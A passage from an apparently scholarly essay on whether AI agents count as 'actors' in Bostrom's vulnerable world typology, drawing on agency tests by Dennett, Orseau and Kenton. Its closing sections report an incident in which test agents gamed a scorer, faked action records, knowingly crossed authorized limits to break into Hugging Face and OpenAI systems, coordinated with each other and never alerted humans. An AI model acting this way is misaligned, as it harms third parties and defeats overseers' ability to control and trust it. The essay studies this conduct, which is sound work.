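Manheim argues for an addition to the typology by replacing Bostrom's urn with a robot that explores a landscape in search of rewards. On Bostrom's account, the robot may walk into a hidden trap, the equivalent of drawing a black ball. Manheim adds that the robot's own digging may weaken the ground until it collapses, even if there was never a trap. Similarly, white and grey balls that are each acceptable can together produce a civilization in which one failure brings down everything else. He argues that if technological development continues indefinitely,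 this fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is practically certain.

In Manheim's simplest model, a system needs all of its *n* components, and component *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ. The chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ). If each component has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system of ten components has a 9.6 per cent chance of failing, and a system of a hundred has a 63 per cent chance. Farms once needed little more than a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, but many now depend on satellites, chip factories and remote servers. Manheim acknowledges that good design can prevent this kind of fragility, as it has in computer networks, but he expects economic pressure to favour efficiency over resilience.

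He justifies the addition by comparing two versions of Bostrom's hypothesis. Proof that the urn holds no black ball would refute the loose version but not the precise one, which refers only to a "set of capabilities" that makes devastation extremely likely. The world could therefore be vulnerable even if no single technology were to blame. He also claims that his wider view leads to some conclusions "strikingly different from, or even exactly contrary to" Bostrom's.

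The argument about the two versions does not apply to misaligned AI, which would be a black ball if any invention is. Manheim's addition covers dangers that no particular invention causes, whereas Type-3 covers what an invention might do after someone has made it.

His paper does help clarify how a new type would relate to the hypothesis. The abstract describes fragile worlds as a "subclass or example" of Bostrom's vulnerable worlds, but the body offers "a fifth possibility" beside the four. Both descriptions fit if a fragile world is a fifth type of vulnerable world. Type-3 would likewise be an additional type of vulnerable world, so someone could accept it without changing the hypothesis itself.

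The precedent is not strong, however. Manheim lists fragile worlds separately, but much of what he describes could arguably go under Type-2b, since many firms each have an incentive to save money in ways that make the whole system slightly more fragile. A reader who thinks Type-2b already covers fragile worlds will probably also think the existing types cover misaligned AI.

### A new category of threat actor

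Bollinger and colleagues make the most direct published claim that AI agents are a new kind of thing to classify. They call a rogue AI agent a "fundamentally novel category of threat actor", the security term for whoever is behind an attack. The established categories include states, criminal groups, insiders and hacktivists (who break into computers for political reasons). Analysts who study these groups assume human motives, human speed, and the limits of human minds and organizations. An autonomous agent might pursue goals that analysts cannot understand, and could work at machine speed on many fronts at once. If a person directs an AI system to do harm, Bollinger and colleagues count the person as the threat actor and the AI as a tool.

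They test the idea by applying the Diamond Model, a standard method that describes an attack in terms of an adversary, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victims. Most of the method still applies, because an escaped agent would have capabilities, use computers and harm people, all of which analysts could look for. The adversary is harder to analyse because the agent has no ideology or associates to trace, and its aims depend on training and rewards that outsiders may not be able to see.

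A new category of actor does not necessarily create a new type of vulnerability, however. Criminals and hacktivists are different threat actors, but members of both groups could belong to the apocalyptic residual. Someone who regards the AI agent as one more actor could accept everything Bollinger and colleagues say about its novelty and still add it to the candidates for Type-2a. Their argument is a stronger objection to the assumption that all the candidates have recognizably human motives.

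Bollinger and colleagues also warn that calling an AI system a threat actor risks anthropomorphizing it. They write that AI systems do not have intentions in the way humans do, and that phrases such as "pursuing goals" may not correspond well to the underlying computation. They mention critics who compare some AI safety research to 1970s research that overstated apes' language skills. They keep the term "threat actor" because it gives analysts a structured vocabulary, and say they make no claim about the philosophical nature of machine agency.

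An investigator can treat the agent's motive as a convenient description, since a profile is useful if it helps to find the system. The Type-3 definition, however, requires the technology to actually become an actor. If the grid agent's "motive" is only a convenient way of describing what its software does, then the agent has no motive or intentions, and its resistance to shutdown is an unusually complicated malfunction. The developers' choices would then be enough to classify the disaster.

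## What makes a system an actor and not a device

Counting the grid agent as an actor, or adding a new type for it, requires explaining why its false fault report was a step towards a goal and not a complicated malfunction. Bostrom does not define "actor", so the standard has to come from another source.

Calling a system an "agent" does not settle whether it is an actor, because the word has several meanings. In law, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. Software does not agree to anything, and a system that defied the company it worked for would fit this definition poorly. In computer science, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces one distinction to Wooldridge and Jennings, who in 1995 described a weak and a stronger notion of agency.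 A system has the weak kind if it works autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds to its surroundings in good time and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger kind adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. The grid agent easily meets the weak definition, and the dispute is about how much of the stronger kind an actor needs.

### The intentional stance

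The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question by asking how we can best predict a thing's behaviour. From the physical stance, we predict it from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. Dennett called anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" an intentional system. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, reads this as the claim that to be an agent is just to be something that people can successfully interpret as one.

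Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground would not explain. Dennett also described a design stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from its intended function. Anyone who took that stance toward the grid agent would wrongly expect the districts to keep their power on the day demand surged.

The intentional stance may be useful only because we don't know in detail how a system works. Somebody who could trace every calculation in the grid agent's software would not need to mention its goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) accepts that whether a system is an agent or a device depends on the observer, and shows how an observer could calculate the answer.

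### Comparing goals with rules

In this scheme, we describe a device by a rule linking inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it tries to achieve. The observer starts by treating the two as equally likely. Let *D* be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, taking all possible rules together, and let *G* be its probability if the system is an agent, taking all possible goals together. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent, given its behaviour, is *G*/(*G* + *D*).

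Suppose a system faces ten different situations and has four possible actions in each. A rule assigns one action to each situation, so there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible rules, which the observer treats as equally likely. The observer also considers four equally likely goals, which require four different actions in each situation. For simplicity, assume the system never makes a mistake. If all ten actions match one of the goals, *G* is 1/4 and *D* is 1/1,048,576, so the odds are 262,144 to 1 that the system is an agent. After one situation, *G* and *D* would both be 1/4 and the odds would be even. The probability of an agent would be 80 per cent after two situations and 94 per cent after three.

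The odds that a thermostat is an actor rather than a device stay close to even. It has two situations (too cold or warm enough) and two actions (heat or do nothing), so it can follow only four possible rules. An observer who considers four possible goals, such as keeping the room near the set temperature or making it as hot as possible, has no reason to prefer describing the thermostat by a goal or by a rule. Orseau and colleagues similarly place the thermostat "on the knife edge", because the rule and the goal are about equally simple to state.

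A game-playing program, by contrast, is much easier to describe by its goal than by its mechanism. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, includes a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas it is easy to say that it wants to win. The same would be true of a strong chess program, and is true of an AI agent with a long task, provided that the agent keeps finding ways round unfamiliar obstacles. A rule for the grid agent would need separate entries for the shutdown system, the rented servers and the locks, but one goal covers all three.

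Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moved around a small simulated world containing walls and four balloons. The method compared the possibility that the triangle was a device, following a rule based on what was in front of it and which way it had last moved, with the possibility that it was an agent trying to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, the odds of an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. After 100 random steps, which neither description predicted well, the method gave a 92 per cent chance that it was a device.

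Another trial is more troubling for anyone who wants to identify a misaligned AI. The triangle headed for one balloon, then changed direction and went to another. When the observer considered only agents with a single fixed goal, a rule predicted the path far better than an agent did. When the observer also considered agents that change their goals, an agent was decisively the better explanation. An analyst who considered only the goals a power company might give its software could make a similar mistake about the grid agent, and would see a malfunction until someone added "keep the index high" to the list of possible goals.

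The list of possible goals can also be too long. In the ten-situation example, an observer who allowed 1,048,576 tailor-made goals could match any behaviour with one of them, and the agent description would lose its advantage. A deeper problem arises when the possible rules include every computer program. A program that works out what would serve a goal, and then does it, is also a rule linking inputs to outputs. Any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device, and the description grows only by the fixed length of the part that does the working out. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by penalizing descriptions that take a long time to compute. They call the resulting probability subjective, which is awkward for the typology because two careful observers could put the same disaster under different types.

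### Whether the system would change course

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its way of choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently.

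The main example is a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If it chooses left, its chance is 30 per cent. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. It also goes left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four.

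A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If its chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it ends up, the mouse has no reason to keep adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The same experiment could in principle expose the grid agent's goal. Engineers could take an isolated copy of the agent and hold the index constant whatever happened to the electricity supply. An agent with the intended goal would continue adjusting its commands to keep the supply steady, but the misaligned agent would stop adjusting them.

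The thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody had altered the heater to cool the room. However, designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say much the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program's policy generally stays fixed after training, so the trained system alone is not an agent, but the system together with its training is.

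A chess network with fixed settings would fail for the same reason. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player won, the network would keep trying to checkmate its opponent. A program that searches ahead using the rules it is given would play differently as soon as somebody gave it the new rules.

An AI agent can qualify as an actor even though the network inside it usually stays fixed while it works. It can read messages, check results and make new plans, so its behaviour can change without any change to the network. If engineers rewired a switch so that the command to cut power restored it, a capable agent would notice and use a different command. One could describe the agent as a single fixed rule whose inputs include the news about the switch, but that description would also fit a person.

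| System | Which predicts it better, a goal or a rule? | Would it change course if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About even | No, unless we include its designers |
| Chess network with fixed settings | A goal | No, unless we include its training |
| Chess program that searches ahead | A goal | Yes, once it has the new rules |
| AI agent with a long task | A goal, if it gets round varied obstacles | Yes, if it notices the change and revises its plan |

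The typology needs to classify a system as an actor based on whether the system itself would adapt while it is doing the damage, leaving out the process that created it. Natural selection can adapt a virus to a new drug, so a virus together with its evolution might count as an agent, and an engineered pathogen would then be an actor as well as a weapon. Including the process would also combine the grid agent with its developers, when the question is whether it is an actor in addition to them.

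Even then, the result depends on which features of the situation the investigator includes. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model omits what an agent values, their procedure identifies whatever directly affects that thing as the goal. The grid company made a similar mistake when it saw the agent keep the supply steady, did not treat the index as separate from the supply, and concluded that the agent valued a steady supply. The procedure can also misclassify the consequences of a decision as decisions if the model omits the real decision. If a model of the blackout left out the engineers and developers, the procedure might therefore attribute their choices to the agent.

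### Beliefs, survival and consciousness

Some philosophers think behaviour is only evidence of agency. List requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. For example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. On this account, the grid agent needs an internal state that functions as a belief that the engineers plan to shut it down. If engineers found no such state, List could deny that it was an agent even if the intentional stance predicted its behaviour perfectly.

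The adaptation test may bring the two approaches closer together. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an algorithm that recovers facts about cause and effect in an environment from how an ideal agent's choices respond to changes in that environment. If an observer can infer these facts from the choices, then whatever produces the choices plausibly represents the facts in some way.

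Other accounts take living things as their model. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) counts bacteria and all other organisms as agents, though its definition allows an agent to have any goal. A stricter definition could require an agent to maintain itself, as organisms do, which might exclude the grid agent because it protects itself only to protect the index. But this requirement would fit Bostrom's typology poorly, because members of the apocalyptic residual may be willing to die. A suicide bomber is clearly an actor because he has a plan, not because his body keeps itself alive until he carries it out.

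Consciousness would be an even more demanding requirement. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences such as pain or pleasure. They are less sure that AI agents lack another kind of consciousness, the ability to represent one's own mental states and use that knowledge to guide action, because AI systems may be able to build models of themselves. This ability could make an agent more dangerous by helping it predict its own mistakes. Whether an agent has experiences seems to make no difference to a forecast of what it will do, if its behaviour is otherwise the same.

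### States and firms as actors

Bostrom's own examples count against requiring consciousness, because he treats states as actors without asking whether a state has experiences. List argues that some organizations really are agents, because we cannot make sense of their behaviour without attributing goals to them. If we need to attribute a property to something to explain it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property, just as physicists have reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. Economists use models of a rational decision-maker to explain firms, and scholars of international relations have used them to explain the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Bostrom's safe first strike scenario relies on the same kind of explanation.

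Not every group is an agent. Pedestrians on a street have no shared goal that would help explain their movements. Workers on strike do cooperate, but List thinks the individual workers remain the agents. This distinction fits the typology quite well. The millions of drivers in a Type-2b vulnerability are many actors, while a government preparing a first strike can be a single actor, even if its ministers disagree.

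Some philosophers doubt that groups are agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List's approach with an evolutionary account of how individual people coordinate. If groups are only coordinated individuals, then "the state attacked" is shorthand for what some officials did, and the case for calling AI an actor loses a useful precedent. But that case is also helped by a difference between the two, since a state cannot act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI system can run with little or no human input. Somebody who reduces states to their officials can still point to the people responsible when a state launches a missile. This is harder with the grid agent, because nobody in the company told it to change the locks.

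Having a maker does not stop something from being an agent. List answers the objection that people built the agent by comparing it to an adult child, who is a separate agent even though parents play a large part in making their children who they are. The comparison cannot show that any particular machine is an agent.

List separates this kind of agency from moral agency, which would allow us to hold a system responsible. The distinction matters in cases such as the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List would consider blaming the company itself, and under some conditions an AI system. Someone could reject that proposal and still explain the sinking by the company's goals and procedures.

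### AI as a tool

*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) argues that AI is a tool, contrary to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that it "is not a tool, it is an agent". In Margaryan's view, an agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate its own conduct and reflect on itself, and machines currently cannot do these things. People use AI to reach their own goals, as they use other tools. She argues that describing machines as rivals or collaborators treats software as a person and transfers agency from individuals to machines or, more accurately, to the people who design and control them.

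This view describes most present uses of AI well. Chai and Railton, who accept the term "AI agents", agree that people still set most of these systems' goals and leave them free to choose only subgoals and plans. But that freedom may be enough to cause a disaster. A passenger who gives a driverless taxi a destination doesn't decide whether it drives on the pavement to get there. In the grid example, the engineers would never have approved the subgoal of disabling the shutdown system.

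Margaryan states that machines lack these four abilities, but she does not examine particular systems. Incidents involving AI agents since she wrote are relevant to whether she is right about forethought. She also recommends that AI remain firmly under human control. The grid company would have agreed, but the recommendation does not help us classify a system after people have lost control of it.

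Her concern about designers is easier to address. Calling a firm an actor does not excuse its directors, and List holds that people can be responsible for an AI system's conduct because they designed, authorized or operated it. We can say both that the grid agent's goal explains the false fault report and that the company was reckless to put it in charge.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) instead compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still "normal" technologies in their sense. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", which they say both utopian and dystopian forecasts tend to do. They also consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. They discuss misalignment, along with accidents, arms races and misuse, but think that people who see AI as a normal technology will choose very different remedies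 from people who see it as human-like. Their general remedy is to make society more resilient to many kinds of failure.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives good reason not to assume that an AI agent will resemble a hostile human or an invading people, but an actor in Bostrom's scheme need not resemble either. States and firms can be actors, though a state is not a species and a firm can pursue profit without anything like a human mind. A normal technology could also contain actors, as the internet would if people ran millions of goal-seeking programs on it.

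Part of their argument concerns how quickly AI will spread. In slides about the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a technology from its development into products and its adoption, and points to a large gap between AI models and useful products. If adoption is slow, it may be a long time before anybody gives an AI agent control over most of the world's power grids. That would make devastation less likely in the meantime by limiting the agent's power, but a weak agent can still have a goal. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that would not be evidence against it.

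### Agency in degrees

Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They describe seven capacities that a system can have to varying extents: representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, estimating the value of possible actions, deciding between them, planning, learning from mistakes, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of them. A sponge larva can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, but it cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and start work when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, as long as we remember how limited they are.

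One could go further and deny that agency is a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects a real division in the world and not just our interests. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that personal identity consists only in more basic facts, such as psychological connections between a person at different times. Similarly, to call something an agent may only be to summarize facts about how it represents the world, makes choices and responds to feedback. The summary works well for people because these abilities usually occur together in us, but in AI systems they may not. For example, a system might plan very well for an hour but have no stable goal from one day to the next, and calling it an agent could then suggest abilities it lacks.

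A common reply is that many useful scientific categories have blurred edges, including species, which biologists still use. On this view, a concept is worth keeping if it helps us predict behaviour, even without a sharp natural boundary. This justifies keeping the concept of agency, but not a sharp division between technologies and actors.

Such a division would hide that one system can be more of an actor in some circumstances than in others. Kenton and colleagues observe that people, too, can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and manipulated like tools in others. An officer acts rather like a device if he launches a missile because of an instruction on a screen, but not if he stops to ask whether the screen is wrong. The grid agent might outwit engineers who try to switch it off, yet keep protecting the index long after everyone else has stopped using it.

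The division also makes it hard to describe damage with several causes. If a company orders its agent to cut costs, and the agent decides on its own to disable safety equipment, the company's motive explains part of the accident and the agent's planning explains the rest. Classifying the agent as only an actor or only a technology would leave out one of these explanations. We would also have to choose a date on which a gradually improving system stopped being a technology, although its behaviour might hardly have changed that day.

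### The standard the typology needs

Bostrom uses actors to explain why devastation would happen and to judge how likely it is, not to decide who deserves blame or whose suffering matters. His typology therefore needs actors to respond to incentives, but it doesn't need them to be conscious or morally responsible. The safe first strike, for example, is dangerous because each government would change its plans if attacking became more or less advantageous. Saying that an AI agent faces an incentive likewise implies that it would behave differently if its actions had different consequences. Kenton and colleagues test for this.

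The same test works for the apocalyptic residual, even though its members are very hard to deter. A fanatic who does not care about prison would still choose another target if he learned that the first was empty. A machine wired to launch a nuclear counterstrike whenever it lost contact with a country's leaders would fail the test, because it would launch even if the missiles could only fall on that country itself. It would therefore be a device, although the people who built it would be actors.

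Orseau and colleagues' comparison is more useful when nobody can run experiments, because it needs only a record of what the system did. A system can pass it and still fail the adaptation test, as the chess network with fixed settings does. Engineers could stop an AI system of that kind by changing what its commands do, because it would keep giving the same ones. An agent that noticed the change would be much harder to stop, and knowing its goals would help them more in predicting what it would do next.

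For the typology, an AI system is an actor to the extent that it would change its behaviour in pursuit of a goal if the consequences changed, and that this goal helps to explain the damage. Being an actor is therefore a matter of degree, and the standard applies to particular systems in particular situations. It also answers the objection that a machine's motive may be only a convenient description, because how an agent would respond to a rewired switch is a fact about the agent, however we describe it.

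This is hard to establish, however. A record of one blackout shows what the agent did when the engineers tried to shut it down, but not what it would have done if a shutdown had left the index untouched. To find out, investigators would have to run the agent again under that condition, preferably without it being able to tell that it was being tested.

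## What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026, and whose goals they pursued

To judge how far an AI agent is an actor, we need to see how it behaves when the likely results of its actions change. An unusually detailed record of this comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human telling them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

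### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions stated that any other method would fail. However, the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which was an accident.

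OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in a software store that the agents shared. Others replied, and the agents began using the store as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

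Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their records and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. So instead of simply submitting the flag, they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, such as replacing the program with an easier one or faking the record of their own actions. Some of them thought Hugging Face might hold clues. On 11 July, one agent showed that it could read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their projects and joined in.

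Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The system classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 as trying to help other agents. Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main reason for about 60 agents. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

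The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. According to OpenAI, none of their efforts improved their scores.

Their mistake is good evidence that they had something like beliefs. A prediction based only on how the scorer really worked would have been that they would submit the flags and stop. To predict what they did, you need to know what they thought the scorer would do. Their false assumption guided several days of work, so it is a good candidate for the kind of representation that List requires of an agent.

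### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning before they acted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

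About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The three investigators could not test it. The transcripts were also far too long for them to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly available model behind the other 5 per cent. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

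In the online comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader objected that this method would fail completely if the models were scheming together. Another argued that an investigation could not be called independent when the company could redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. Both objections are reasonable, but they affect some findings more than others. The size of the message board is fairly certain because the investigators had a copy of its contents. The agents' motives are less certain, and an overly charitable analyst would tend to make the agents look more like faulty tools. Finding no evidence of plans against humans is therefore less reassuring than it would be if people had read everything.

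### A tool that pursued its task too far

On one reading, the agents were tools that took an assigned task much too far. OpenAI attributes much of their behaviour to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. In a well-known earlier case, a program that was supposed to win a boat race learned to collect the same targets repeatedly without finishing the course. Few people would call that program an actor with plans of its own.

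The internal model's training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent whose task was to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the web page had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and training rewarded that too. The tool reading fits both cases well, because the agents were trying to produce the result the task measured, although nobody would have approved of their methods.

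The same reading explains which agents ended up on the message board, since agents with a task they could finish mostly had no reason to look for help. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from this group made up 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed on the board. If that figure counts each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

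The agents also showed little sign of trying to do harm. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. One agent obtained a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It refrained because of the ethical risk but continued with the rest of the attack. When the company locked the agents out, one of them assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

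The agents' deception was mostly aimed at the scorer. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked records of the agents' actions, and these fakes were all small, obvious tests. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, although some described malicious changes to Hugging Face's files in innocent terms. An agent hiding a plan from its developers would presumably have paid more attention to them.

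Finally, OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Its researchers later repeated the test with the instructions and software that customers use. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. One would expect this of a tool that works badly in the wrong setting, but people also behave better when someone states the rules clearly and watches them, so the result doesn't exclude the other reading. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its products are safe.

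### An end that nobody assigned

Alternatively, the agents may have been actors pursuing their own goal. Their instructions limited them to the intended flaw, and many recognized that Hugging Face was off limits. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Unlike a faulty sensor, which has no record of the correct reading, these agents could state the limit and then cross it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

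The agents' sacrifices for one another are harder to explain as excessive devotion to a task. Some experiments on the scorer required an agent to submit its work early or disable the program it was supposed to exploit, so it would probably fail and only the others could use what it had discovered. One agent coordinated much of this research and appointed recruiters to find volunteers with little computing time left. One volunteer with a lot of time left worried about giving up its chance but then agreed. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials for what they called the "collective".

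These sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many of the volunteers had already seen the flag by cheating and believed the scorer would fail them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. OpenAI also trains its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it thinks the agents extended this habit to strangers on the board. Nobody assigned them the goal of helping the collective, but that goal may be a by-product of training rather than a sign of loyalty to other machines.

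The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators classified, 25 joined partly because another agent had given them work. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent recognized that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. These orders came from other agents, whereas in the saboteur's version of the grid they come from a person who intends the damage. The chain began with an agent that could not finish a task a human had given it, and nobody at the start had asked for an attack. Each agent could be seen as a tool that accepted orders from the wrong source, which helps explain why the attack started but is a much weaker explanation of why hundreds of agents with other tasks joined it.

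In several cases, agents also changed course when the results they expected changed, which is the behaviour that Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test checks for. One agent invented a device that would send the others information about the scorer after its own run had ended. It prepared a more ambitious version for itself, but removed it after estimating that the device had more than a 10 per cent chance of ruining its submission and less than a 5 per cent chance of helping. When another agent's experiment permanently ended that agent's run, the others warned against repeating the experiment. The coordinating agent sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face and the test programs. It appeared to lose interest in the attack when they found none, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

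None of these cases was a controlled experiment, and the agents' written reasoning may not fully reflect how they reached their decisions. But together the cases make it hard to describe the agents as following a fixed rule. They also count against Margaryan's claim that machines cannot act with forethought, because an agent that prepares a message for others to receive after it stops running is planning ahead in a fairly ordinary sense. The standard for an actor is whether the system would adapt in pursuit of a goal that helps explain the damage. By that standard, the agents were actors to a considerable degree while they were running, and their goal was to get a passing score by fooling the scorer.

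### An unwanted goal and a lasting one

OpenAI wanted the agents to show whether they could exploit a particular flaw. Many instead tried to pass by any available means, so they were misaligned. But their unwanted goal may have been short-lived. An ExploitGym task ends when the agent submits its answer, unlike the grid agent's open-ended task, and the investigators did not report any agent that carried a goal of its own from one task to the next.

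The agents also did less to protect themselves than the instrumental convergence thesis might lead us to expect. One volunteer decided to run an experiment after another agent told it to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Some hesitated, including one that mentioned in its reasoning a "gut" feeling against throwing away its remaining time. But they seemed to value the chance to pass, and they were often willing to stop when they thought that chance was gone.

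The agents did collect resources. Agents with different tasks looked for the same credentials and access, often without a clear idea of how these would help. This gives some support to the part of the thesis about resources, which Gallow doubted. The evidence is weak, though, because the thesis is about agents with many different goals, and these agents were all trying to pass the same test. Nearly all were also copies of the same model.

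The agents' joint project lasted longer than many of the agents did. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more computing time. This newcomer became the coordinating agent and directed much of the later work. List argues that an organization can be an agent in its own right, and this group might be one too, though a rather disorganized one. OpenAI quotes a complaint on the board that some agents had ignored requests to pause and were blocking everyone else's work. Still, a group that stores its plans where newcomers can find them could pursue a goal for much longer than any of its members.

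Agents also kept building message boards. OpenAI traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked whether anyone had a file it needed. The company cleared that board on 6 July without understanding its importance, and new agents had built others by 8 July. The new agents could not have read the old messages, so the habit probably came from training. But repeating a habit across many tasks is different from pursuing a goal that connects them.

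The difference affects what kind of disaster such agents could cause. An agent with a temporary goal can do great damage while it is running, especially if it controls something important, but it has much less reason to spend years secretly gathering power. A disaster that required years of secret preparation would need either agents with lasting goals or a group whose project continued after its members were gone.

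Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and gained full control of a research computing cluster. Wijk and colleagues did not examine these events because OpenAI had excluded them from the investigation. Their findings about what the agents wanted therefore don't apply to the agents that attacked their developer, which is the behaviour one would most like to understand in a misaligned AI.

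### Copies of one model

If all the copies of a model share one fixed disposition, either all of them will attack or none will. If they diverge independently, they will behave more like a human crowd. The July attack fits neither pattern exactly.

The investigators counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and were active during it. More than 90 per cent of them quickly joined. At least one refused, saying the activity was malicious. In another case, an agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. A second agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. A reader commenting on the investigation pointed out that the second agent had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and devised the method that opened the company's files. So copies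 differed from one another, and a single copy could be strict about one kind of wrongdoing and relaxed about another.

About 500 of the 1,200 agents that used the board did not take part in the attack. Many of them were probably not running at the time, so the figure is not a count of refusals. Similarly, the 1,200 were at most 6 per cent of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, but the rest may never have found the board.

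The agents that joined also did not decide independently. Participation rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within hours, after one agent confirmed that the method worked and posted the news. This sudden rise suggests that the agents were responding to the same news and to one another. The total alone would not prove much, since 533 agents deciding independently, each with a 90 per cent chance of joining, would produce about the same number. One agent said it was continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

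It is difficult to say how much of the agreement came from the shared model and how much from the shared board. Researchers could find out by giving copies of the model the same opportunity without letting them communicate, and counting how many attacked. But OpenAI has deactivated the model and says even its own researchers cannot use it.

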